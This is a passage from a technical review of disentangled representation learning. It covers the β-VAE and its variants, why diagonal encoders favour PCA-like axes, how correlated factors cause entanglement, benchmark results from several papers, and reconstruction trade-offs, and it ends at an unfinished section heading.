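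Mathieu and colleagues prove that the β-VAE objective is then exactly the same for every rotation. Let the encoder output a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and covariance *S*(*x*), and let *R* be a rotation. A second encoder with mean *R*μ(*x*) and covariance *RS*(*x*)*R*<sup>T</sup>, paired with a decoder that first rotates the latents back, has the same reconstruction term. It also has the same KL term, since the prior looks the same from every angle. This holds for any β. Up to a rescaling of the latents, they show, the β-VAE objective equals the ordinary VAE objective plus

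$$\frac{\beta-1}{2}\ln|S(x)|$$

Here |*S*(*x*)| is the determinant of the encoder's covariance, so raising β rewards noisier encodings. This noise controls how much the encodings of different images overlap, but does not directly affect the direction of the axes. On dSprites, Mathieu and colleagues found that raising β under the isotropic prior did not improve disentanglement, but using a prior with a different variance in each dimension did.

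The proof requires an encoder that can output the rotated covariance, but most encoders can't because their *S*(*x*) is diagonal. If the two noise variances are 0.01 and 0.81, a rotation of 45° changes both to 0.41 and adds a covariance of 0.40, which a diagonal encoder can't express. The objective therefore depends on the rotation, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out which rotation optimises it.

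They start from an observation about trained VAEs, whose latent dimensions usually divide into a few with little noise and a remainder that the decoder ignores. For the low-noise dimensions, the part of the KL term that depends on the noise is roughly −½ ln σ² per dimension. A given KL cost therefore fixes the product of the noise variances, and training can only choose how to share the noise out. In one of their examples, a linear decoder computes three outputs from latents *x* and *y*:

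$$(4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y)$$

Noise in *x* adds (4² + 3² + 5²)σ<sub>x</sub>² = 50σ<sub>x</sub>² to the expected squared error, and noise in *y* adds only 3σ<sub>y</sub>². If the product of the two variances is 1, the total error is lowest, at 24.5, when most of the noise is in *y*. After a rotation of 45° the coefficients are 30.5 and 22.5, so noise in either dimension adds a lot of error, and the lowest possible total is 52.4. The ideal rotation is close to the original one and gives 23.2. At that rotation, the two latents change the outputs in directions at right angles to each other, as the components in PCA do.

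Rolínek and colleagues prove that the same holds locally for nonlinear decoders, where distributing the noise optimally makes the effects of different latent dimensions orthogonal around each input. They also tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE an encoder with a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, this model's average disentanglement score (a variant of MIG) was 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, while the usual diagonal β-VAE scored 0.33.

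Mathieu and colleagues allow the encoder any covariance and find that no rotation is better than another. Rolínek and colleagues prove the same for that case, then show that restricting the covariance to be diagonal favours PCA-like directions. They assume that researchers originally adopted the restriction for computational convenience, hence the "by Accident" in their title. If they are right, the alignment comes mostly from the form of the encoder's noise and much less from the pressure towards independence.

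The mechanism is weak when two factors affect the image about equally, because every rotation then does similar damage. That may be why the grids in *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment* were so often rotated at β = 1, because moving an ellipse sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up. Hristov also tried images that varied only in the colours of the object and the background. Again at β = 1, an example trained for 100 epochs was rotated and one trained for 300 was aligned, so the length of training may also matter.

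The diagonal encoder also has the drawback that it must treat the factors as independent given any one photograph, as well as across photographs. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is the sum of the lighting, the lightness of the apple's skin and some noise, all independent with variance 1. For a pixel of known brightness, stronger lighting makes darker skin more likely, and the correlation between lighting and skin lightness is −0.5. The factors are therefore dependent given the photograph, although they are independent across photographs. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, show that this conflict is general. Raising β strengthens independence given the input, but the true factors are independent only across inputs. In a solvable linear model and in simulations with handwritten digits, the latents came closest to the true factors at an intermediate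 β.

The argument about PCA directions applies less widely to classifiers, because it concerns a decoder that minimises squared error. A classifier trained jointly with such a decoder should show some of the same effect. Without a decoder, training does not push the classifier's representation towards the directions in which images vary.

### Why the alignment depends on the data

PCA directions describe how pixels vary in a particular collection of images, and they may not match the factors people would name. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, suspected that VAE-based methods do well on the standard synthetic datasets because the directions happen to match the factors there. They proved that a simplified linear VAE learns the same axes as PCA, and argued that a nonlinear VAE's axes depend on the variation among similar images.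 Small changes to every image could therefore rotate the axes without changing the factors.

To test this, they trained β-VAEs many times on the same data and picked the most entangled and the most disentangled result. They then trained a network to compute a faint pattern from each image's true factors and add it to the image, so that the entangled code became better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse. Every image kept its factors, and no pixel could change by more than a small fixed amount. They then trained new models on the altered images.

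On 3D Shapes, the designed pattern lowered the average MIG of the β-VAE from 0.60 to 0.09, that of the β-TCVAE from 0.58 to 0.24, and that of FactorVAE from 0.27 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left the β-VAE at 0.66, so the drop was due to the pattern's structure, not its size. The factors were still recoverable, since permutation contrastive learning, which uses the order of images in a sequence and no VAE, scored 0.44 without the pattern and 0.47 with it. Results on dSprites were less clear, since random noise alone lowered the β-VAE from 0.23 to 0.14, but the designed pattern lowered it further, to 0.07.

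Two of the three methods that collapsed explicitly penalise total correlation, so penalising dependence directly did not prevent the collapse. The altered images were designed to make VAEs fail, and nothing suggests that ordinary photographs are as unfavourable. Zietlow and colleagues do not settle whether real data have the structure that favours VAEs. A developer who trains on apple photographs would have to check that each dimension the VAE learned corresponds to a property a person can name.

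### How a label can make the penalty merge two cues

An independence penalty has the same value for a readable code and an unreadable rotation of it. Labels can make the penalty lower for the unreadable code. Latent dimensions that track the same label are correlated, so moving their shared evidence into one dimension reduces the penalty. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows that the encoder can do this without losing any accuracy.

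Let *y* be +1 for ripe apples and −1 for unripe ones, with both equally common. A person could read ripeness from two cues, redness *r* = 2*y* + ε₁ and softness *q* = 2*y* + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal noise. Each cue has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 4 because both contain 2*y*, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. The encoder could instead output a scaled sum and difference:

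$$u = \frac{r+q}{\sqrt2} = 2\sqrt2\,y + \frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{r-q}{\sqrt2} = \frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The label cancels out of *v*, and the two noise terms are independent, so *u* and *v* are independent. All the evidence about ripeness is now in *u*. A classifier that predicts "ripe" whenever *u* is positive is right with probability Φ(2√2) = 99.8%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and no classifier using both cues can do better.

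| Latent dimensions | Correlation across all apples | Correlation within each class | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness and softness | 0.8 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Scaled sum and difference | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Redness only | none (one dimension) | none (one dimension) | 97.7% |

The two readable cues have a total correlation of about 0.58 nats, while the sum and difference have a total correlation of zero. Since encoding the sum and difference instead loses no accuracy or information, training with an independence penalty should move the encoder towards that code. The encoder could also lower the penalty by dropping softness, but the error rate would then rise from 0.23% to 2.3%.

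The merged code gives a poorer explanation. The best head on the readable cues gives each cue a weight of 4. For an apple with redness 3 and softness −0.5, redness therefore contributes 12 to the log-odds of "ripe" and softness contributes −2. A person can see that the apple is very red but rather firm, and might want to check it. With the merged code, *u* is 1.77 and its weight is 5.66, so the explanation is a single contribution of 10 from something like "general ripeness".

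A developer could calculate the penalty separately within each class, where the cues are independent because only noise varies once the class is fixed. The penalty is then zero for the readable code, the merged code and every other rotation of the two cues, so it no longer favours merging but doesn't favour the readable code either.

### What labels and several tasks can add

Within-class independence can help identify the individual factors if the classes differ in the right way. Suppose softness varies twice as much among unripe apples as among ripe ones, while redness varies equally in both. Any two linear mixtures of these cues will then be correlated with each other in at least one class, so a penalty on within-class dependence would single out the cues themselves. Research on nonlinear independent component analysis has developed this idea into theorems about identifiability, which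 is how closely a perfectly trained model must recover the true factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, summarise the results for one family of methods. If the factors are independent given some side information, such as the time of recording, and that information changes their distributions in a rich enough way, training recovers each factor individually, up to an invertible change of scale. If the information changes only one aspect of each distribution, training recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture.

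Their own theorem covers ordinary classifiers with no independence penalty. It assumes that each class has a central point on a sphere in the latent space, that the inputs of a class scatter evenly around that point, and that different latents always produce different inputs. It also requires enough classes, well spread over the sphere. Under these assumptions, an encoder and linear head that minimise the cross-entropy perfectly recover the true latents up to a linear transformation.

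In simulations that matched these assumptions, with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned latents explained 99.8% of the variance in the true ones. This fell to 82.1% with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5% when the inputs of each class lay very close to its centre. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to recognise only the category of the object in standard synthetic datasets, then tried to predict other factors from the networks' representations with a linear predictor. For a convolutional network on dSprites, the predicted and true horizontal positions had a correlation of 0.99, although predictions from the raw pixels already reached 0.92. On photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the pixels.

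Reizinger and colleagues describe some of this as disentanglement, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition. Under the theorem, the latent space represents the factors linearly, and each dimension may mix all of them. Someone who has values for colour can use this result to find its direction, though it gives little help in naming the existing dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover a classifier with five latents and only two classes, "ripe" and "unripe", because two class centres can't be well spread over a five-dimensional sphere.

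Lachapelle and colleagues obtain individual factors by training one encoder for many tasks, each with its own linear head, and requiring the heads to be sparse, so that each uses few latent dimensions. For a task that depends only on colour, the head needs one weight if colour has its own latent dimension, but two if a rotation has mixed colour and size across two dimensions. Over many tasks, only an encoder that separates the factors allows every head to use as few dimensions as its task requires.

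Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the optimal encoder recovers each factor individually, up to order and scale. They assume that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others, and that tasks using the same factors weight them in varied ways. The proof also assumes infinitely many tasks. Without the sparsity requirement, the guarantee is only that the encoder recovers a linear mixture of the factors. Unlike an independence penalty, their method allows correlated factors. In regression tasks they built from 3D Shapes, it recovered strongly correlated factors well, while independent component analysis, applied to latents learned without sparsity, did worse as the correlation rose.

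These tasks were random sparse sums of the true factors, so they fitted the theory by design. Developers also can't use prediction error, the usual test, to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty, because mixed and separated latents can fit held-out data equally well.

A single task is not enough, as the apple example shows. If "ripe" is the only label, a sparse head works best with the merged dimension *u*, because it needs only one weight on *u* but two on redness and softness. Sparsity then favours the same unreadable code as the independence penalty. Adding a second task that depends only on redness and a third that depends only on softness would reverse this preference, because each new task would need two weights on the merged code but only one on the readable cues.

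### Should concepts be independent at all?

Some researchers also doubt that the right factors are independent. Mathieu and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for synthetic images, whose designers vary each factor separately, but a potentially harmful one elsewhere. Real images may have dependent factors, far more factors than the model has latents, or no well-defined set of true factors. They see independence as one of several possible structures and think developers should state their choice explicitly in the prior. They trained a VAE on small pictures of clothing, using a prior that favours sparse latents. In traversals, one dimension changed the gap between trouser legs and another changed the width of a dress's collar. These results are evidence about the decoder and come from a few selected examples.

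Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, try to reconcile the two camps. They borrow from epistemology a distinction between simple ideas, which people perceive directly and can't break down, and complex ideas built from them. Their example is an apple, a complex idea that combines simple ones such as colour, shape and taste. They propose two corresponding levels of latent variables. "Atomic" variables should be independent of each other, while complex ones may be dependent because they can share atomic causes. On this account, researchers disagree because some have studied datasets of simple properties and others datasets of complex ones.

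The proposal explains why "ripe" and "sweet" may be correlated without any fault in the representation. Its weak point is the claim that simple properties are independent. People can't perceive colour as a combination of simpler properties, but colour may still be correlated with size in a collection of photographs. Wang and Yao added a total correlation penalty to a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes, and reported better disentanglement scores on dSprites than eight other methods. Their experiments can't settle whether simple properties are independent, because they used only datasets that Wang and Yao regard as purely atomic, and the factors of dSprites are independent by construction.

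Simple properties can also be correlated because they share a cause. An apple's variety determines both its size and its colour, and ripening, which nobody sees directly, makes it both redder and softer. Many of the properties useful for classification will be correlated in this way, since the label is often the shared cause or closely related to it.

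## Experiments on data with known factors

In theory, latent dimensions can line up with the factors of variation, but researchers need experiments to find out how often they do. These experiments require inputs whose true factors are known, so most researchers use images generated by a computer program.

dSprites contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 positions in each direction, which makes 737,280 images. Because each combination appears exactly once, the factors are independent, and the program's records give their values for every image. A researcher can therefore calculate the DCI disentanglement score or MIG for any encoder. 3D Shapes works the same way, with 480,000 images and six factors, among them wall colour and viewing angle.

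These collections leave out much of what makes real data difficult. Their factors are few, take evenly spread values and have no hidden common cause, whereas in photographs of apples, variety affects both size and colour. The experiments also leave two steps of the argument for independence untested. The factors of dSprites already have everyday names, so the experiments don't test whether people would recognise them, and most include no classifier whose decision a person could try to follow. The scores compare the latent dimensions with the program's records, without anyone interpreting the dimensions. Tests with participants would be needed to find out whether people understand high-scoring models better, even on dSprites.

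### Method, penalty weight and random seed

The largest of these experiments appears in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with the same network architecture. They used six methods (the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and both versions of the DIP-VAE), with six penalty weights for each method, on seven datasets. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training and the order of the data.

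Averaged across datasets and disentanglement metrics, the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores. The method and penalty weight together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor penalty weight often scored higher than one with a good weight if its seed was luckier.

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys, the choice of method alone explained 71% of the variance in the DCI score. On 3D Shapes it explained only 21%, but the method and the weight together explained 78%. On a version of dSprites with noisy backgrounds, the seed accounted for 58%. These shares also depend on which weights the researchers tried, and a narrower range would probably have made the weight look less important.

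The influence of the seed would matter less if developers could recognise which runs had produced disentangled latents. Locatello and colleagues tested whether they could identify these runs without factor labels, using measures such as the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the estimated total correlation. None of the measures tracked the disentanglement scores consistently, so a developer can't find the most disentangled model by choosing the one with the most independent latents.

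Settings did not transfer well between datasets either. When the researchers took the method and weight that scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time. When they also switched to a different disentanglement score, this fell to 54.9%. A developer who tunes a β-VAE on dSprites and then trains it on apple photographs should expect little benefit from the tuning.

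### Repeating the original β-VAE result

Higgins and colleagues reported that a β-VAE scored 99.2% on dSprites in a test they designed. The test takes pairs of images that share the value of one factor, and a linear classifier must identify that factor from the differences between the images' latents. In *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original type of network and β = 4. Over four runs their models averaged 89.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. PCA averaged 89.0% and a plain VAE 82.4%.

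Two choices reported only in the original paper's appendix help explain the gap. Higgins and colleagues discarded the worst half of their training runs, and they left shape out of the factors the classifier had to identify. When Fil and colleagues put shape back in, the β-VAE's average fell to 74.5%. A convolutional network did better, often coming close to 100% without shape and reaching about 90% with it, so a suitable architecture can achieve high scores on dSprites.

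The meaning of such a score is less clear. PCA did as well as the β-VAE in the first comparison, although PCA features usually mix factors. Fil and colleagues also inspected latent traversals from models with nearly perfect scores and judged that generally only two of the five factors had been learned well. That judgement rests on a few examples and concerns the decoder, but it suggests that representations can score highly on this test even when a person would find them confusing.

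On more complex rendered scenes of a robot arm, the best scores came from β = 0.1, a weaker penalty than in a plain VAE. But no setting worked well, and scores averaged only about 35% across all values of β. Fil and colleagues suspect that a model has to reconstruct its inputs well before a stronger penalty can improve disentanglement. They ran only three seeds per setting on these scenes, which is too few to say much about the best β, given how much Locatello and colleagues found that seeds matter.

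In *Analyzing disentanglement of visual objects in semi-supervised neural networks*, Zaharia, Peters and colleagues (2019) showed on one simple dataset that a β-VAE can fail to separate the factors even when its encoder is capable of separating them. Their images showed a white disc in front of a larger, blurred blob, and only the horizontal and vertical positions of the two objects varied. A four-layer convolutional encoder trained with supervision separated the four coordinates perfectly. In a β-VAE, the same encoder separated them only partly, and raising β made both the separation and the reconstruction worse. Their conference abstract gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

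The dataset was unfavourable for a β-VAE because it varied only in position, like the ellipse images whose grids Hristov often found rotated at β = 1. The supervised encoder's success doesn't extend to ordinary classifiers, because the encoder presumably learned from the positions themselves, whereas the label "ripe" doesn't specify where in the latent space each factor should go.

### Training on correlated factors

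In the experiments so far, the true factors were independent, the case independence penalties are designed for. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) deliberately correlated two factors, such as object size and viewing angle in 3D Shapes, by sampling training images so that the two tended to rise together. A parameter σ set how far pairs of values typically strayed from the trend line, as a share of each factor's range, so a small σ means a strong correlation. They trained 2,880 models with the same six methods and another 1,380 with a form of weak supervision.

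The apple example shows why correlation causes trouble. Suppose size *s* and colour *c* each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The encoder can satisfy an independence penalty without losing information by using

$$u = \frac{s+c}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-c}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

These two are independent and standard normal. The first measures how large and red the apple is overall, and the second measures how much larger it is than expected from its colour. Other independent codes are possible, such as one with a dimension for size and a dimension for how much redder the apple is than expected from its size. But no independent code can have one dimension for size alone and another for colour alone, because re-encoding each factor separately can't remove the dependence between them.

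Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, then under mild assumptions a generative model can match the data distribution exactly only if its latents are entangled. Total correlation is the same for a readable code and its rotations when the factors are independent, but when they are correlated, the training objective favours an unreadable code.

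The trained models showed the same pattern. Träuble and colleagues examined the model with the highest DCI score among the 180 trained on 3D Shapes with the strongest correlation. Two of its latent dimensions each changed both size and viewing angle, one along the trend line and the other across it. To measure this over all the models, the researchers used an entanglement score for pairs of factors, which is higher when the two are harder to separate in the latents:

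| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, but the rise was large only on 3D Shapes. On the robot arm, even at the strongest correlation, the pair was not much more entangled than the typical uncorrelated pair, at 0.16. Disentanglement scores over all factors did not reveal the problem, presumably because the well-separated factors dominate the average. A developer who relied on the overall DCI score could miss the one pair of properties that the model failed to separate.

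The mixing can also affect decisions. Träuble and colleagues considered a case in which one of the correlated factors is a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and a predictor uses the latents to estimate the other factor. Their measure of unfairness, based on the mutual information between latents and factors, increased with the correlation between the two factors.

The models still encoded both factors. The model with the two mixed dimensions could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data, and the latent values for these images extended the existing pattern in an orderly way. The mixing can therefore be undone. In the apple example, *s* = 0.95*u* + 0.32*v* and *c* = 0.95*u* − 0.32*v*, so a developer could recover size and colour by estimating a few coefficients from a small number of labelled apples.

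Träuble and colleagues used boosted trees to find the two mixed dimensions, fitted a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000, it fell only to 0.15, still well above the 0.08 of models trained without correlation. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

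The linear repair fails if the correlated factors are spread over more than two dimensions, or if a factor, such as colour category, has no natural order. A small neural network can help in those cases. With either method, the repaired dimension predicts a labelled property, and its name comes from the labels rather than from the independence penalty.

Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without labeling which one. β-VAEs trained this way on 3D Shapes often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. Collecting such pairs would be practical for some properties of apples, since a photographer can easily move an apple or change the lighting. Pairs that differ only in redness would be much harder to collect, because ripening makes the same apple both redder and softer.

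### Comparison with concept labels

If a representation needs labels to become readable, a developer might prefer to train on labelled concepts from the start. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared disentanglement with concept-based methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes. They compared a VAE trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts labelled concepts and then predicts the class from them. A third method, CME, learns to extract concepts from the hidden layers of a classifier already trained on class labels.

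The VAE and the concept bottleneck model both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before they predicted the concepts with more than 60% accuracy on average. With the same number of labels, the concept bottleneck model generally did better, which is unsurprising because its training optimises concept accuracy directly. Träuble and colleagues needed far fewer labels, but they used them only to disentangle two dimensions of an already trained model.

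The VAE also had trouble with concepts that change few pixels. When the position of the figure varied over a wide range, the VAE learned the other three concepts much less well, while the concept bottleneck model was far less affected. This would be expected, because the reconstruction term gives more weight to large changes in the image.

The CME experiment is the most informative about classifiers. Kazhdan and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks, in which the class depended entirely on one concept, partly on one concept, or partly on two. They used 500 labelled images to extract all the concepts. The extracted models predicted the class accurately in every task, but they predicted a concept less accurately the less the class depended on it. Training on the label apparently preserved the information needed to predict the class and made the rest harder to recover. This loss may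 vary a lot between networks, since Reizinger and colleagues recovered horizontal position almost perfectly from a network trained only to recognise shapes.

These comparisons measure how accurately concepts can be predicted, and for the VAE the predictor was a set of boosted trees that could use every latent dimension. High accuracy would therefore show that the latents contain a concept, but not that any single dimension represents it. The comparisons also don't show how a plain β-VAE would have done, because Kazhdan and colleagues left unsupervised VAEs out of the data-efficiency experiment.

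### The effect on learning later tasks

Bengio and others expected disentangled representations to make new tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on 10 to 10,000 examples to predict each factor from a frozen encoder's output. On the versions of dSprites, models with higher disentanglement scores generally gave more accurate classifiers. The relationship was weaker on 3D Shapes and weak or absent on Cars3D, a collection of car images.

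To see whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples a classifier needs, the researchers divided each classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio. They also found too little evidence to conclude that lower total correlation in the latents makes the classifiers more accurate. They advise caution about these negative results, since few of their models were well disentangled.

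van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, thought that predicting single factors was too simple a test. They built puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the solver must choose from six candidates. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant (all three objects might have the same colour, for instance), and the correct image continues that rule. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders on dSprites and 3D Shapes, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on their latents. Networks that received more disentangled representations learned to solve the puzzles from fewer examples.

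The two studies are compatible, because a benefit may appear only when a task requires comparing several factors across several images. These puzzles also especially suit axis-aligned representations. If colour has its own latent dimension, a network can detect constant colour by checking that one number stays the same, whereas in a rotated code it must first find the combination of numbers that encodes colour.

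It is harder to establish whether disentanglement caused the improvement. Locatello and colleagues had warned that some disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information a representation holds. Van Steenkiste and colleagues raise a similar concern about explicitness, which is how easily a simple model can predict a factor's value from the latents. They note that most of their encoders reconstructed the images well, so the amount of information should have differed little between them. But good reconstruction does not separate the effect of explicitness from that of disentanglement.

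*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) later repeated the puzzles on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of images, but its results don't resolve the matter. With few training examples, the encoders that reconstructed their inputs better also led to better reasoning, and the advantage disappeared with more examples. The paper presents this as agreeing with van Steenkiste and colleagues. But a low reconstruction error also suggests that the latents hold more information, so the correlation fits either explanation. A more direct test would rotate the latents of a well-disentangled encoder and train the same reasoning network on the original and rotated latents. Rotation keeps all the information and leaves every factor just as easy for a linear model to read, so any difference in reasoning would have to come from the alignment between latents and factors.

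If confirmed, the benefit would show that neural networks learn faster from disentangled representations, which is only indirect evidence that people understand those representations better.

### Tables instead of images

Recent studies have moved from images to tabular data. In *Structural Equation–VAE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider tables whose columns fall into known groups, as when several survey questions measure the same attitude. Their model gives each group its own encoder and its own part of the latent representation, and adds a separate latent for disturbances that affect all the groups. They switch each of the model's penalties on and off to see how much it contributes.

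At every sample size from 2,000 to 50,000 rows, switching on the KL penalty changed the DCI disentanglement score by 0.002 or less, far below the uncertainty of the estimates. A penalty on total correlation raised the score by 0.068 with 5,000 rows but by only 0.012 with 50,000. The full model scored above 0.75 on the larger samples, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over the β-VAE and similar methods to the grouping of columns.

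The simulated data favoured that conclusion because Zhang and colleagues generated each group of columns mainly from its own factor, which made the model's structure correct by design. Once the structure has separated the factors, a penalty can add little. A total correlation penalty may matter more in a VAE without groups. If a developer knows which measurements belong together, such as several readings of an apple's colour and several of its firmness, building that knowledge into the encoder seems more promising than tuning a penalty. The experiment included no classifier, so it doesn't show whether a classifier head would use the separated factors in a way people can follow.

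*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* suggests why a strong KL penalty may suit images better than tables. Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, so an encoder can discard a lot and still reconstruct the image. The columns of a table usually overlap less, so the same penalty may remove information that the reconstruction needs. Lang, Rahman and Liu therefore combine a total correlation penalty with an adjustable target for the KL divergence, which lets a developer separately control how dependent the latent variables are on each other and how much information they carry. Across seven tabular and image datasets, they report a better overall balance between disentanglement and reconstruction than five other VAEs achieved under the settings they tried.

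They also adapt latent traversals to data that can't be viewed as images. Their program traverses each latent dimension and records how much each column of the data changes, producing a grid that shows which columns each dimension affects. Since the same factor may appear in the third dimension after one training run and the seventh after another, the program matches dimensions across runs before averaging the grids. Developers can use the procedure on real tables because it doesn't require known factors. Like an ordinary traversal, however, it describes the decoder and not a classifier's decision.

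## The cost in reconstruction and classification accuracy

A stronger penalty usually makes a VAE's reconstructions worse, but a classifier loses accuracy only if the discarded detail affected the label. For example, a classifier may label an apple as accurately as before if the encoder drops the leaves behind it, but less accurately if the encoder drops a bruise.

### Rate and distortion

Information theory describes lossy compression by its rate, the amount of information the code uses for each input, and its distortion, the error that remains after decoding. In a VAE, the averaged KL term serves as the rate and the reconstruction error as the distortion. Each nat of rate adds β to the loss, so reducing the rate by one nat lowers the loss only if distortion rises by less than β.

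*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a channel to which sampling adds noise. To lower the KL divergence, the encoder has to move the latent means of different images closer together or add more noise, and either change makes the images' latent distributions overlap. The decoder then sometimes receives a value that is more likely to have come from another image, and its output becomes more like that image.

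A simple case shows how the error depends on β. Suppose each factor follows a normal distribution, affects the image linearly in a direction of its own, and contributes variance σ² to the pixels. With *R* nats, the smallest possible squared error on that factor is

$$D = \sigma^2 e^{-2R}$$

If the decoder assumes pixel noise of variance 1, the β-VAE minimises *D*/2 + β*R* for each factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives an error of *D* = β on every encoded factor. A factor whose variance σ² is below β isn't worth encoding. The following table shows the results for three factors with invented variances.

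| Factor | Pixel variance | Error at β = 1 | Error at β = 4 | Nats at β = 1 | Nats at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 50 | 1 | 4 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| Size | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Bruise | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 3 | 11 | 3.55 | 1.61 |

The bruise disappears first because it changes the fewest pixels, however much it matters to a buyer.

Burgess and colleagues saw a similar order on dSprites. They gave a simplified model the true factors, trained it to choose how much noise to add to each, and raised its total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats the model encoded only the two positions, and it added size at about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8, when they looked almost identical to the originals. Shape takes only three values, so 1.1 nats would be enough to identify it, but at 5 nats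 a shape classifier would have had no information about shape.

The KL term is an upper limit on the information in the latents, because it also includes how far their overall distribution departs from the prior. Identifying any one of the 737,280 dSprites images takes at most 13.5 nats, so at least 10 nats of the 23.8-nat KL term were not information about the image.

### The size of the loss and two ways to reduce it

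*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual account that a higher β improves disentanglement but worsens reconstruction. Measured results match this account only roughly. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) compared ordinary VAEs with β-VAEs on dSprites and three datasets of more complex scenes: MPI3D and Isaac3D, which show a robot arm, and Falcor3D, which shows a living room under changing light.

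| Dataset | Higher β | Reconstruction loss at β = 1 | Loss at higher β | MIG at β = 1 | MIG at higher β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2 | 12.46 | 25.04 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Isaac3D | 2 | 13.37 | 17.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| MPI3D | 2 | 11.21 | 15.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Falcor3D | 4 | 215.03 | 105.17 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On dSprites the reconstruction loss doubled and MIG nearly tripled. On MPI3D the reconstructions got worse and MIG did not improve. The better reconstruction on Falcor3D can't be an effect of β alone, since a heavier penalty on information never improves the reconstructions of a fully optimised model. It probably reflects how the researchers picked models. They trained each method with many learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, then kept the run with the best disentanglement score, whatever its reconstruction loss. The trade-off is not universal, since Dervishaj and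 colleagues found no consistent one in recommendation models.

Burgess and colleagues proposed to avoid the trade-off with the method later called AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the target *C* for the KL divergence. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \gamma\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big|$$

On dSprites, *C* rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and a γ of 1,000 kept the divergence close to *C*. A fixed β penalizes every nat throughout training, whereas this schedule eventually lets the encoder use 25 nats without penalty.

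On a coloured version of dSprites, different latent dimensions controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour. Burgess and colleagues found the reconstructions hard to tell from the originals by eye, but did not support that judgement with reconstruction errors. In a classifier, the final *C* would also have to be high enough for the latent dimensions to encode the factor that determines the label, and a developer can't know that value in advance.

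Another remedy is to penalise total correlation separately, as FactorVAE does. This should harm reconstruction less, because latents can become independent without losing information, as with the apples whose size and colour are correlated. *Disentangling by Factorising* reports lower reconstruction error for FactorVAE on dSprites over ten seeds. At the settings that gave the best disentanglement, the error was over 60 for the β-VAE and about 40 for FactorVAE, which also had higher disentanglement scores.

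### A β-VAE with a classification head

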